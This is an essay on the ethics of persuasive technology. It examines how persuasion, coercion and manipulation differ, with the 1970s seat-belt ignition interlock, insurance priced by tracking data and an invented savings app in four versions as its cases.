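# Persuasion, coercion and manipulation in technology design: judging systems that change behaviour without users feeling pressed

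## Technologies built to change behaviour, and the question they raise

Persuasive technology is any interactive system designed to change what its users think or do. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) gives the examples of a pill bottle whose cap flashes orange when a dose is due and an app that shows people who want to stop drinking how much money they have saved. *Persuasive Technologies and the Right to Mental Liberty* (Ligthart, Meynen and Douglas) describes a car system that, depending on the version, either warns a driver who exceeds the speed limit or presses back against the accelerator pedal, though the driver can override the pressure at any time.

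Few people would object to a flashing bottle cap. It is harder to judge a system that changes the behaviour of most of its users when hardly any of them report feeling pushed. Its makers may take the lack of complaints as proof that it respects people's choices, while a sceptic may take the success rate as proof that it does not. Whether either figure supports a moral conclusion depends on what kind of influence the system exerts.

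### Computers as persuaders

The psychologist BJ Fogg gave the field its first name, "captology", short for "computers as persuasive technology". According to MIT Technology Review (2010), Fogg coined the term in 1993 as a graduate student at Stanford, when he still had to prove by experiment that computers could change behaviour at all. A few such systems were older than the name, including the Body Awareness Resource Network, which dated from the late 1970s and aimed to change adolescents' behaviour by teaching them about smoking and drugs. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) invited other researchers to take up the subject and gave as one example a pocket organiser that would motivate college students to spend their money wisely.

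A year later, *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) gave a fuller definition of persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings ...". The word "attempt" makes intention part of the definition. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them to, because nobody intended that effect. Computers have no intentions either, so Fogg located the intention in the people who build them, give them to others, or adopt them to change themselves. A savings app can involve all three if a bank designs it, an employer hands it out and an employee installs it to save more.

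This early definition excluded no method of influence. Fogg counted some technologies he thought ethically questionable as persuasive, including an installation program that seemed to require users to register with the company, then automatically dialled the company to transfer their personal information. The paper treated avoiding deception as a value designers ought to respect, not as part of the definition.

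Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* (2003) defines persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour "without using coercion or deception", and adds that persuasion implies voluntary change. Fogg recalls asking students for examples of persuasion on the web. Some brought in banner advertisements that reported false emergencies, such as a computer running short of resources. Fogg answers that these advertisements might well change what people do, but they fall outside the field because they rely on deception.

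Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), in *Persuasive Systems Design*, kept the exclusion but broadened the rest of the definition. Under their definition, a persuasive system may reinforce, change or shape attitudes or behaviour. Reinforcing an attitude means making it more resistant to change, and shaping one means forming a pattern where the person had none before. Researchers still use these definitions. Kaptelinin, Kilic and Lindgren (2026), in *Behavior change beyond intervention*, quote both Fogg's 1998 definition and the later one, but note that some dispute the later one.

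### What the definition takes for granted

The installation program was a dubious kind of persuasive technology under the 1998 definition, but it does not count as one under the 2003 definition because it misleads people about registration. The program is the same in both cases, and anyone deciding which label fits must first find out what it does to its users.

The standard definition of persuasive technology excludes coercion and deception. This exclusion is harmless when it marks out a field of study, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses the label as evidence. A company that describes its product as persuasive technology implies that the product does neither, even though the company may not have checked. Smids (2012), in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, therefore treats voluntariness as something to assess, and as the most important ethical question about these systems.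 The assessment has to consider whether outside influences control the user and whether the user acts intentionally. A definition cannot settle these questions in advance, because the answers may differ between systems and perhaps between users.

The formula also has a gap: it mentions coercion and deception but not manipulation, and a system can play on somebody's fears without lying. Jacobs reads the standard definition as excluding manipulation too. Ligthart and colleagues exclude only its extreme forms, such as hypnosis and indoctrination, along with direct physical effects on the brain. They also point out that the use of a technology can be coercive even when the technology is not, which inspecting the software alone would not reveal. Similarly, a court can compel someone to attend an anger management course that itself involves no threats.

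Other researchers have dropped the exclusions. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, reports a definition by Kampik and colleagues that covers any information system that proactively affects behaviour "in or against the interests of its users". A neutral definition like this is arguably safer for reviewers, because they can classify a product as persuasive technology before deciding whether it coerces, deceives or manipulates.

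### Three kinds of influence and two questions

Philosophers commonly divide influence into persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion in the strict sense, called rational persuasion, gives people reasons and evidence to weigh, and they can reject reasons they find weak without being worse off. Coercion uses force, or a threat that removes a person's acceptable alternatives, as when a robbery victim hands over a wallet because refusing would be worse. Manipulation misuses the way a person decides, for example by stirring up fear out of proportion to the danger. Theorists dispute its exact definition, and some doubt that one definition can cover every case.

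*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of how to test AI models for manipulative abilities, divides the field differently. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing belief or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Coercion remains separate, as a forced restriction of a person's choices. Showing that a system persuades therefore leaves open whether it is legitimate, whereas under the three-way scheme it would rule out manipulation.

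Calvaresi et al. (2025), in *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, offer a simpler mark of persuasion: it leaves people all the alternatives they already had. This separates persuasion from coercion well enough, but it is less useful for separating persuasion from manipulation, because a flatterer or a scaremonger can also leave every option open. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the three-way division to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, but acknowledges that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as an open issue.

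The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes two questions about an influence. The identification question is which of these kinds it belongs to, and the evaluation question is whether it is wrong and why.

The answers constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence apart from rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion could ever be legitimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Few people would accept so radical a conclusion, which rules out coercion in every case, along with charm and rousing speeches in a good cause. Classifying an influence as coercion or persuasion doesn't settle whether it is permissible either. Jacobs allows coercion where a person is a danger to themselves or to others, and holds that persuasion can be impermissible,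 depending among other things on whether it fits the person's own goals.

### Two arguments from the figures

Someone who defends a successful system on the ground that its users feel no pressure is relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of this form:

1. A coercive system would be felt as pressure.
2. The users of this system report no pressure.
3. So the system does not coerce.
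4. Influence that does not coerce is persuasion.
5. Persuasion is legitimate.
6. So the system is legitimate.

A survey can supply only the second step. The first is a general claim about how people experience coercion. The fourth leaves no room for manipulation, and readers may miss this because the standard definition of persuasive technology does not mention manipulation either. The fifth answers the evaluation question and sounds most plausible when "persuasion" means giving reasons, but in the fourth step the word has to cover everything that is not coercion.

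Design advice further complicates the second step. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa advise designers to make persuasive systems open about their aims and also unobtrusive, meaning that they should not disturb people in the middle of what they are doing. For example, a reminder to take blood pressure medicine should not go off while the user is giving a presentation. This advice is sensible, but a designer who follows it is working towards a system that few users will find pushy, whatever else it does.

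The opposite argument starts from the system's success rate. People differ in their incomes, plans and patience, so if they were deciding for themselves, they would make different choices. Because the system brings most of them to the same choice, the critic concludes that it must be controlling them, and that a system that controls its users is not legitimate, however contented they are. Smids also says that coercive and manipulative technologies exercise control, but identifies it by the means used, which are force or a credible threat in coercion and, in manipulation, an influence that users do not notice and cannot control. The critic instead infers control from the size of the effect.

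The defender has to show that people always feel coercion and that anything short of coercion is legitimate persuasion. The critic has to show that a system can succeed on this scale only by control.

### A savings app in four versions

An invented example makes the test easier to apply, and personal finance is a realistic setting for one. In 1998, Fogg listed personal finance among the problems that persuasive computers might address, and *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology* (Timmer, Kool and van Est, 2015) cites the budgeting program You Need a Budget as an existing example.

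Imagine an app that encourages people to save for retirement. It raises the number who save from 30 in every 100 to 80. In a survey, 95 in 100 users say they felt no pressure. At least 50 in every 100 users therefore save because of the app. At most five of them can have reported pressure, so at least 45 changed their behaviour without reporting any. The app has four versions, and these figures are the same for all of them.

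- **Version A** shows each user an accurate projection of their pension.
- **Version B** preselects saving, so that a user who does nothing saves.
- **Version C** makes switching saving off take six screens, which most users never see.
- **Version D** uses a learning system that sends each user the message that works best on that user, at moments when the user seems anxious.

Version A is close to a textbook case of rational persuasion, because the projection is evidence the user can weigh. Version B gives no reasons and relies on a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Version C makes leaving harder, but not impossible.

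Version D is the hardest to classify under the standard definition. Its messages may all be true and it may leave every option open, so it need not involve deception or coercion. It resembles the systems that worry Faraoni, which build a profile of one person's habits and biases and keep rearranging what that person sees until they reach their target. A shopkeeper can guess that a picture of a baby will influence some customers, but a system of this kind can record how often such a picture has influenced a particular customer, and in what circumstances.

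Neither way of measuring the app would reveal these differences. Fogg recommended behaviour change as the test of a persuasive computer partly because researchers can measure it without relying on self-reports. The count of savers is such a measure, but it doesn't show how the app got them to save. The survey does rely on self-reports, but it covers only what people felt.

However, both arguments are based only on these figures. If the defender's argument is sound, version D is acceptable along with version A, and if the critic's is sound, version A is unacceptable even though it only shows people an accurate projection of their own pensions.

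## Coercion: force, threats and blocked options

The defender's argument starts with the claim that people feel coercion as pressure. Testing this claim requires a stricter notion of coercion than the everyday one, which includes even advertising and family expectations.

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes two types of coercion. Physical coercion moves or confines the body, as when someone pushes a person to the floor or imprisons them. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own choice, usually by threat, as in a robbery. Almost all theorists also require a human coercer, so a blizzard that closes a road coerces nobody, though a person who closes it with a barrier might.

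### Coercion by threat

Most modern work on threats starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the slightly simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a person P coerces another person Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action, A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
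4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly to make that consequence less likely.

In a robbery, A stands for keeping the wallet. Under the fifth condition, coercion must succeed to count as coercion, so a robber whose victim runs away has only attempted it. The sixth excludes cases where the victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. A robber may therefore make the same threat to two people and coerce only one of them. Some theorists reject the success condition and treat coercion as a technique, whether or not it works. Their definition is more useful for judging a device, because a reviewer can apply it to the design before knowing which users gave in.

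The six conditions are too broad. A course handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), describes a listener who threatens to switch off a hearing aid if the speaker says another word. The speaker may stop because of the threat, but continuing would have been pointless rather than harmful. Nozick therefore adds the condition that defying the threat must leave the victim worse off.

Nozick also distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose a factory owner announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a warning if the owner would close the factory because it would lose money once unionised, but a threat if the point of closing is to make the union vote unattractive.

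Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion, which draws on how American law treats contracts, plea bargains and blackmail, proposes a two-part test. P coerces Q if P's proposal is wrongful and Q has no reasonable choice but to give in. A proposal is wrongful if P would make Q worse off than Q ought to be, typically by violating Q's rights. Kiener illustrates the second part with two threats. Someone whose flowers will be trampled unless they commit a murder can and must refuse, but someone who will lose an arm unless they damage a car may give in.

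The first part of Wertheimer's test makes a moral judgement part of the definition of coercion. On this view, a police officer who is entitled to shout "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce. Theorists who define coercion without moral terms would call the threat coercive and perhaps justified. The non-moral definition has an advantage for judging technology because it lets a reviewer say what a system does before deciding whether its makers had the right to do it.

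### Threat or offer: the baseline problem

A threat would leave a person worse off than some point of comparison, and an offer would not. Philosophers call that point the baseline, and the two obvious candidates are what the person could expect to happen and what the person was owed.

The two baselines, what the recipient can expect and what they are owed, usually lead to the same classification, but not in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with what anybody is owed. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

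*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, adds a third possible baseline, which is how the proposal feels to the person who receives it. If this were the only baseline, the defender's claim that people feel coercion would be almost true by definition. But Wertheimer treats it as one of several, and holds that the right baseline depends on what a charge of coercion is meant to establish, such as that a contract is void or that somebody is not to blame.

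Insurance priced by tracking data shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020), in *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, discuss insurers that want customers to wear step counters or share their location, and cite reports that one American life insurer intended to sell policies only to customers who track their fitness. Suppose a customer pays 100 euros a month for life insurance and can reasonably expect to keep paying that amount. The prices are invented, but the classification under the expected baseline follows Loi and colleagues.

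| The insurer's new terms | Baseline: the expected price | Baseline: what the customer is owed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 euros with a step counter, 100 without | Offer | Offer |
| 100 with, 130 without, in order to obtain the data | Threat | No threat |
| 100 with, 130 without, because rising costs force the increase | Warning | No threat |

The right-hand column assumes that nobody has a moral right to buy life insurance at a particular price. Loi and colleagues think this makes the moral baseline uninteresting, because under it an insurer could threaten customers only in special cases, such as after promising them stable prices. They therefore use the expected price as the baseline instead.

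The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objects that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer, according to another handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026). Loi and colleagues can answer part of this, because they count a price rise as a threat only if its purpose is to make refusal less attractive. A baker who charges more to earn more is not trying to discourage people from buying bread, so on their account the price rise is not a threat.

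Loi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that a customer who could have moved to a cheaper insurer, but was too busy or lazy to look, was coerced into wearing the step counter. Wertheimer's second part implies that this customer was not coerced, because the customer had an acceptable alternative. That seems the better answer, since otherwise almost any inconvenience would be enough for coercion.

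The customer also faces identical prices in the last two rows. The rows differ in the insurer's finances and purposes, and Loi and colleagues concede that in some cases only insiders could tell which row applies. Customers might feel equally cornered in both.

### The car that would not start

Few American drivers wore seat belts around 1970. In cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years, lap-belt use ranged from 9 to 16 per cent, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested. From January 1972, federal rules required new cars without automatic protection to have a warning light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver set off unbelted. Drivers got round the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it fastened behind them.

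The safety regulator then required an ignition interlock from August 1973 in new cars without automatic protection such as airbags. Manufacturers could formally choose between the two, and most chose the interlock, as White (1983) recalled for the US Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*. A sensor in the seat registered a person's weight, and the starter would not work until the belt for that seat was pulled out more than four inches or buckled. The system also checked that the person sat down before fastening the belt, to stop people getting around it by leaving the belt permanently buckled.

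Belt use rose sharply at first. Observers at 138 roadside sites found that 59 per cent of drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. A second study, in 19 cities, found rates of about 67 and 28 per cent. The Transportation Research Board reports that the gain shrank as motorists learned to disconnect the interlock or work around it.

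*Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (Brey, 2006) describes how some drivers got around the seat-belt interlock by buckling the belt and stuffing it under the seat, while many had the mechanism illegally removed. Drivers also had to belt in any heavy package they put on a seat, and the system often failed and stopped the engine. Some opponents went to court, arguing that the interlock violated their civil liberties. Others wrote to Congress, and according to TIME's *SAFETY*, the volume and vehemence of their letters helped to persuade the House of Representatives to vote 339 to 49 to end the requirement. A White House statement on the final act (Ford Library, 1974) calls the interlock's goal "laudable" but the system "intensely unpopular with the American motorist".

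The act of October 1974 barred the regulator from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. The replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a later test with rental cars, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the eight-second version wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of drivers with no reminder.

Brey calls the interlock a "coercive mechanism", and the protesters would have agreed. On Nozick's account the case is less clear. The regulator wanted to stop unbelted driving, and drivers buckled up because the car would not start otherwise. But a driver who refused faced no punishment, only a stationary car, much as the speaker in the hearing-aid example faced only a deaf listener. On the other hand, a stationary car can cost someone a day's wages, and most drivers expected a car to start whether or not they wore a belt. Under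 Wertheimer's test, the answer depends on whether drivers had a right to travel unbelted. The two sides disagreed about that right, so they could have described the mechanism in the same way and still argued over whether it coerced anyone.

The difficulty arises because the interlock worked mainly by obstruction, which makes an unwanted choice harder or impossible instead of giving reasons against it or punishing it. Drivers could buckle up and go, or stay where they were, but they could not drive unbelted. An older definition by the philosopher J. R. Lucas fits this better, because it counts as force preventing someone, despite all their efforts, from doing what they want and could otherwise have done alone. By that standard, the interlock coerced the drivers who tried and failed to defeat it, but not those who got around it by stuffing the belt under the seat.

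Brey also warns against settling the question by counting how many people object, since a majority can be wrong to find a technology unacceptable. For the same reason, a majority's contentment cannot settle it either.

### Limiters, pedals and hotel keys

Lockton (2005), in *Everyday things & persuasive technology*, thinks most products designed to control their users would count as coercive under Fogg's definition. Comparing a few devices suggests that this category needs to be divided by what a user who objects can still do.

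A speed limiter that cuts engine power prevents fast driving. Brey considers such limiters coercive, though possibly justified if gentler measures have failed and a democratic decision supports them. A pedal that presses back against a speeding driver still lets the driver speed. Some hotels attach a heavy weight to the room key so that guests will leave it at reception. Guests can still carry the key around town, and Brey finds it hard to see the weight as a sinister instrument of coercion.

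The limiter and the key may be equally effective, with nearly everybody driving at the limit and nearly everybody handing in the key. They differ in what happens to the exceptions. Lockton quotes advice that devices that force a particular action should be reliable and should distinguish "legitimate violations from illegitimate ones". A driver accelerating out of danger has a good reason to exceed the limit. A limiter without an override prevents this, whereas the stiff pedal leaves the decision with the driver.

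### When a costly exit becomes coercion

For Smids, an action is voluntary only if it is intentional and no outside influence controls the user. The robbery victim shows why the second condition is needed. Handing over a wallet to save one's life is intentional and sensible, and Thomas Hobbes even held that covenants made out of fear could be valid, but the robber controls what the victim does. A driver who buckled up under protest also acted intentionally, but an outside influence controlled what the driver could do.

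A user may also not be coerced and still not act intentionally. In version B of the savings app, which preselects saving, a user who never notices the setting is under no force or threat, but it is doubtful that this user is saving intentionally.

Version C, where switching saving off takes six screens, raises the harder question of how strong an influence must be to control someone. If the six screens take five minutes and similar apps have a single switch, the maker has made leaving worse than users could expect. It may also be worse than they are owed, since the money is theirs and the extra screens serve only to wear them down. The philosopher David Zimmerman proposed comparing a person's situation with the one they would be in if the other party had not interfered, and this baseline supports the same conclusion.

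All this bears on whether the obstruction is wrongful, but it does not show that users lack an acceptable alternative. Most people can accept five tedious minutes to regain control of their money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would probably not say a trivial threat had coerced someone, even if they gave in to it. Version C therefore obstructs its users but does not coerce most of them.

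Making it harder to leave becomes coercion when users stay because they have no acceptable way out. A compulsory phone call during office hours is still a nuisance. A fee of a month's wages, or the loss of everything saved so far, would leave many users with no acceptable way out, and those who stayed for that reason would be coerced. No particular number of screens or euros marks the boundary, and it differs between users. A rich user could pay the fee, while a blind user may be unable to leave if doing so requires getting through six screens that do not work with screen-reading software.

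The philosopher Joel Feinberg would go further and measure coercion by how unwelcome the alternatives are to the person facing them. Someone who dreads forms could then be coerced by ordinary ones. This standard takes individual differences seriously, but awkwardly, it also means that threatening to pat someone on the back is coercive if they fear it enough. Although designers cannot anticipate every private fear, they can anticipate some differences between customers, such as that some are blind.

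Most users of version C never see the six screens and keep saving out of inertia. The screens are not part of their reason for staying, so under Nozick's sixth condition the screens do not coerce them. The obstruction affects people who set out to leave but give up at the fourth screen, and people who never start because they have heard how long it takes, much like a subscription that is tedious to cancel.

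### Whether people feel coercion

A case in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* bears directly on the defender's first step. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes to find himself with a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. Locke concludes that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. If he doesn't know the door is locked, he has lost the option of leaving but doesn't feel the loss.

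The seat belt interlock of the 1970s made many motorists feel controlled, as Marist Poll notes, but drivers who already buckled up out of habit similarly had little occasion to feel that they could no longer drive unbelted. In the 2000s, the Transportation Research Board expected that most motorists would not even be aware of well-designed belt technology, because they already buckled up.

A design can also make users feel pressed without coercing them. Ford's belt reminder of 2000 chimed and flashed for six seconds, paused for thirty, and repeated this for up to five minutes. A driver might have found it maddening, but could still drive unbelted. The noise makes refusal less pleasant, so a nagging reminder can meet several of Nozick's conditions. But it fails the second part of Wertheimer's test, because putting up with a chime is an acceptable alternative to buckling up.

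Discomfort may sometimes be severe enough to count as coercion. Kiener cites an argument about researchers in El Paso who put mirrors inside shopping carts to make people more conscious of their weight while buying food. The mirrors blocked no purchase, but on this argument the shame they caused could be so painful for some shoppers that it became coercive. Even if this is right, it shows only that some felt pressure is coercive, whereas the defender needs to show that all coercion is felt.

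A defender can reply that Locke's man is unfree but not coerced, a distinction Nozick also drew. In an example from the handout on Nozick, a person who does not know that he would be caught and punished for robbing a bank is unfree to rob it, but nobody has coerced him into not robbing it. A threat coerces only someone who knows of it and complies partly because of it. Locke's man does not know about the lock, so the lock is not part of his reason for staying.

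The reply works for threats but is less secure for force. Lucas regarded imprisonment as the central form of coercion, and whoever locked the door has arguably imprisoned the man even if he never tries to leave. But Lucas's definition of force also mentions things that people want to do and cannot, and this man does not want to leave. Bringing him to the room is a clearer case of force, because somebody moved him without asking while he slept, though he did not feel that either.

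A narrower version of the first step still holds. People who are coerced by a threat know about it and comply partly because of it. Even then, they may not report feeling pressured. Many people respond to threats calmly and deliberately, and someone who has lived with threats for years may take them for granted. The slave in Nozick's example might well be relieved by the owner's proposal.

The reply also helps the defender less than it seems to. Suppose the makers of version C delete the six screens and leave no way to switch saving off. Users who had never looked for one would notice no difference, so they would have no reason to answer the survey differently. The defender could truthfully say that no threat had coerced these users, even though they could no longer stop saving.

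## Persuasion: by reasons only, or also by feelings and defaults?

The defender's fourth step is that influence which does not coerce is persuasion. If persuasion means only giving reasons, the step is false, because a preselected setting influences users without giving them reasons or forcing them. Some ethicists also count appeals to feeling and defaults as persuasion, and on their definition the step is more likely to be true.

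### Persuasion as giving reasons

The medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that a persuaded person comes to believe something "through the merit of reasons another person advances", a phrase Jacobs quotes to illustrate the narrow view. On this view, a doctor persuades a patient to take a drug if the patient agrees because the trial results are convincing, but not if the patient agrees because the doctor is charming, even if the results are lying on the desk.

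The definition explains why persuasion is well regarded, since someone who offers reasons treats the other person as able to judge them. The problem is how to classify influences that fall between rational persuasion and coercion. In 1986 Beauchamp, writing with Ruth Faden and Nancy King, called them all manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this would make it manipulation for a professor to offer students extra credit for attending a lecture, or for someone to compliment a partner after a hard day.

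Blumenthal-Barby would call this middle ground "nonargumentative influence" rather than "manipulation". Framing, defaults and subconscious cues bypass reasoning, often without the person noticing. Social pressure and appeals to fear or desire counter reasoning, and people usually notice them. An appeal to a social norm can work either way, so a reviewer cannot classify a message by its wording alone. Someone who hears that 86 per cent of people wear seat belts may wear one without knowing why, whereas an employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers knows where the pressure comes from.

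People can also steer others by choosing which reasons to give. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, describes a doctor who tells a patient, Craig, at length about the benefits of assistive technologies and hardly mentions their drawbacks. Every reason may be true, and Craig may weigh each one carefully, but the doctor has chosen them to lead him to one answer. Brown concludes that persuasion is influence aimed at a particular outcome, whereas informing people has no such aim.

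A defender of the narrow definition can reply that the doctor's reasons do not convince Craig by their merit, because their merit depends partly on what the doctor left out. This seems right, but it makes the definition harder to apply, because a reviewer judging whether an app persuades by reasons has to know what evidence the app omits as well as what it displays.

### Arguing with a device

The philosopher Andreas Spahn judges persuasive technology by the standards of discourse ethics. This theory, associated with Jürgen Habermas, derives moral rules from what people take for granted when they try to convince each other by argument. Anyone who argues in good faith presents their message as comprehensible, true, truthful (they mean it) and legitimate (they are entitled to make the demand). Spahn argues that a device carries a message from its designers to its users, so the same four standards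 apply to it.

Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, give the example of a blinking light in a car that amounts to the command "Put on your seatbelt!" The light is comprehensible if the driver can tell which warning it is, and its message is true only if the belt is undone. The message must also be truthful, which means that its makers are sincere. A savings app would fail this demand if it showed a correct pension projection under the heading "We want you to retire comfortably" when its makers only wanted the fees.

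Nickel and Spahn also distinguish symmetrical communication, in which each side can evaluate the other's reasons and respond to them, from asymmetrical communication, in which the recipient cannot reply or criticise. The response can be private, so a reader who silently rejects a leaflet's argument has still responded. A road sign is asymmetrical but harmless because it only informs. But when designers use asymmetrical communication to change behaviour, they bypass the user's own judgement, which is wrong under discourse ethics even if the new behaviour is good for the user.

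Critics object that most persuasive devices offer no arguments. An accelerator pedal that presses back against a speeding driver conveys no claim that could be true or false, and a driver who disagrees with it has no one to argue with. Standards meant for people in a debate would therefore fit only the few devices that present arguments. If those standards were applied strictly to the rest, nearly the whole field would fail them, including the pill bottle whose cap flashes when a dose is due.

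Nickel and Spahn concede that most existing devices are closer to asymmetrical communication, and they place persuasion between convincing people and manipulating them. They require that a device promote a value its users share or would agree to, and they recommend devices that adapt to each user's values, so that designers don't have to guess those values in advance.

The pill bottle easily passes this weaker test. The patient has already decided to take the medicine, ideally after a proper conversation with a doctor, and the cap only helps them remember. Version D of the savings app also adapts to each user, but this is less reassuring because it adapts to what gets that person to act when they are anxious, which may have little to do with what they value.

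### Adding feelings and defaults

Jacobs gives up the restriction to reasons. On the broad definition, persuasion includes framing, defaults, appeals to emotion or authority, and peer pressure, provided the influence meets three conditions:

1. **Open options:** it does not significantly block or burden any option.
2. **Awareness:** the person knows that somebody is intentionally influencing them, and knows how the influence works.
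3. **Interests and goals:** the influence serves the person's best interests and fits their own goals.

Jacobs bases these conditions on criteria for acceptable nudges that the economist Richard Thaler published in a 2015 newspaper article, and on Blumenthal-Barby's questions for deciding when nonargumentative influence is compatible with autonomy. Like Jacobs, Blumenthal-Barby asks about open options and awareness, but instead of interests and goals, she asks what the person's attitude is, or would be, towards being influenced by this method in this context.

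For her, doing badly on the questions counts against an influence, but the influence may still be right. Her example is a doctor whose patient will lose the ability to make medical decisions without a psychiatric drug. The doctor plays down the drug's risks by describing them in between its benefits. Jacobs instead uses the questions to define persuasion, so an influence that fails them is not persuasion.

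Jacobs's definition has odd results. Suppose someone takes a job because a friend gave them honest and relevant reasons to, but the job is bad for them. Most people would say the friend persuaded them, but by Jacobs's definition the friend did not, because the influence did not serve their interests. Jacobs also holds that whether persuasion is permissible depends partly on its fit with the person's goals, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that already guarantees the fit.

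One of Jacobs's own cases shows that a person's goals can conflict with their interests. Elisa, an invented woman in her early twenties with an eating disorder, uses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal, which rewards progress with badges and lets users compare themselves with others. She can see the badges and can ignore them, and the app fits her goal of losing weight, but it harms her. The same badges may serve both the goals and the health of another user, so on the broad definition the same design would persuade that user but not Elisa. A reviewer therefore could not apply the definition to the design without knowing who uses the app.

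### Cigarette pictures and interview clothes

Pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets test both definitions. Most smokers already know that smoking causes lung disease, so the pictures add little evidence. If they work by disgust and fear, they are not persuasion in the narrow sense. They do not coerce anyone either, so if persuasion, coercion and manipulation are the only categories, they must be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this implausible and says that graphic portrayals of such dangers are not obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new.

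The broad definition handles this case better. Smokers can still buy the packet, and the picture's purpose is obvious. It serves their health, but it fits their goals only if they want to quit. Blumenthal-Barby guesses that most people would endorse the pictures or at least not reject them, but admits that majority endorsement does not settle the matter for individuals who object. She also argues that a health agency can use the pictures without treating smokers as incompetent, because it is countering cigarette advertisers' appeals to feeling.

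Brown is more doubtful. He discusses an invented campaign called "Quit Smoking", in which a public health agency combines pictures of diseased lungs with true statements about risk, a request to imagine one's grieving family, and a list of what the health service could buy with the money saved. Brown grants that strong feelings sometimes make people's beliefs more accurate by making them take seriously a danger they had underrated. Strong feelings can also keep people from considering the actual size of the risk. A fright could therefore help one smoker weigh the reasons and stop another from doing so, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

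Dressing up for a job interview is a milder case. A good suit is poor evidence of how a candidate usually looks or works, so its effect on the interviewer is not rational persuasion. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be odd to call dressing up manipulation.

Jacobs's definition also fits this case poorly. The interviewer can reject the candidate and knows why people wear suits to interviews. But candidates dress up for their own benefit, and if the suit leads the interviewer to choose the weaker applicant, it works against the interviewer's interests. Blumenthal-Barby's question about attitude works better here, because interviewers expect candidates to dress up and seldom mind.

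She gives expectations a large role in general. Few people object when a shopkeeper displays expensive goods prominently, or when a woman buys a new lawnmower because she knows her tool-loving husband will then mow the lawn. They may well object to a doctor who quotes whichever risk figure is most likely to make a patient take a preventive drug, or to a government that pumps the smell of fruit through public transport to encourage healthy eating. These techniques are not obviously worse than the shopkeeper's or the wife's, but people have reason to expect something different from their doctors and governments.

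In *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Smids (2011) proposes a position between the two definitions. It is based on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that distinguishes two ways of taking in a message. On the central route, people think through the content with some effort, while on the peripheral route they respond to cues such as an attractive speaker. According to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, the route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability to process the message. Smids argues that persuasion must leave the central route open, whichever route the person takes.

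This proposal gives sensible answers in both cases. A smoker who flinches at the picture can still think about the risk, and an interviewer who likes the suit can still read the application. But leaving people able to think cannot be enough by itself, since a person can think hard about a well-made lie and believe it. The proposal is also unclear about people who do not know there is anything to think about. Users of version B can consider whether to save, but nothing prompts them to.

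### Defaults, framing and the crowded subway car

Defaults can have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of American retirement plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49 to 86 per cent. Defaults can also protect people. In an experiment reported in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that participants refused to let a website track them. However, *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* stresses that it is still uncertain which nudges are highly effective.

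Framing, like a default, leaves the options unchanged. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive than if the surgeon says that 10 per cent die. Both statements give the same information, so better reasons cannot explain the difference in consent.

Defenders of such nudges often argue that somebody has to choose a presentation anyway. Spelled out, the argument runs:

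1. Whoever offers a choice must present it in some way.
2. Every presentation steers some people.
3. So nobody can offer a choice without steering people.
4. Doing what one cannot avoid is not manipulation.
5. So choosing a presentation on purpose is not manipulation.

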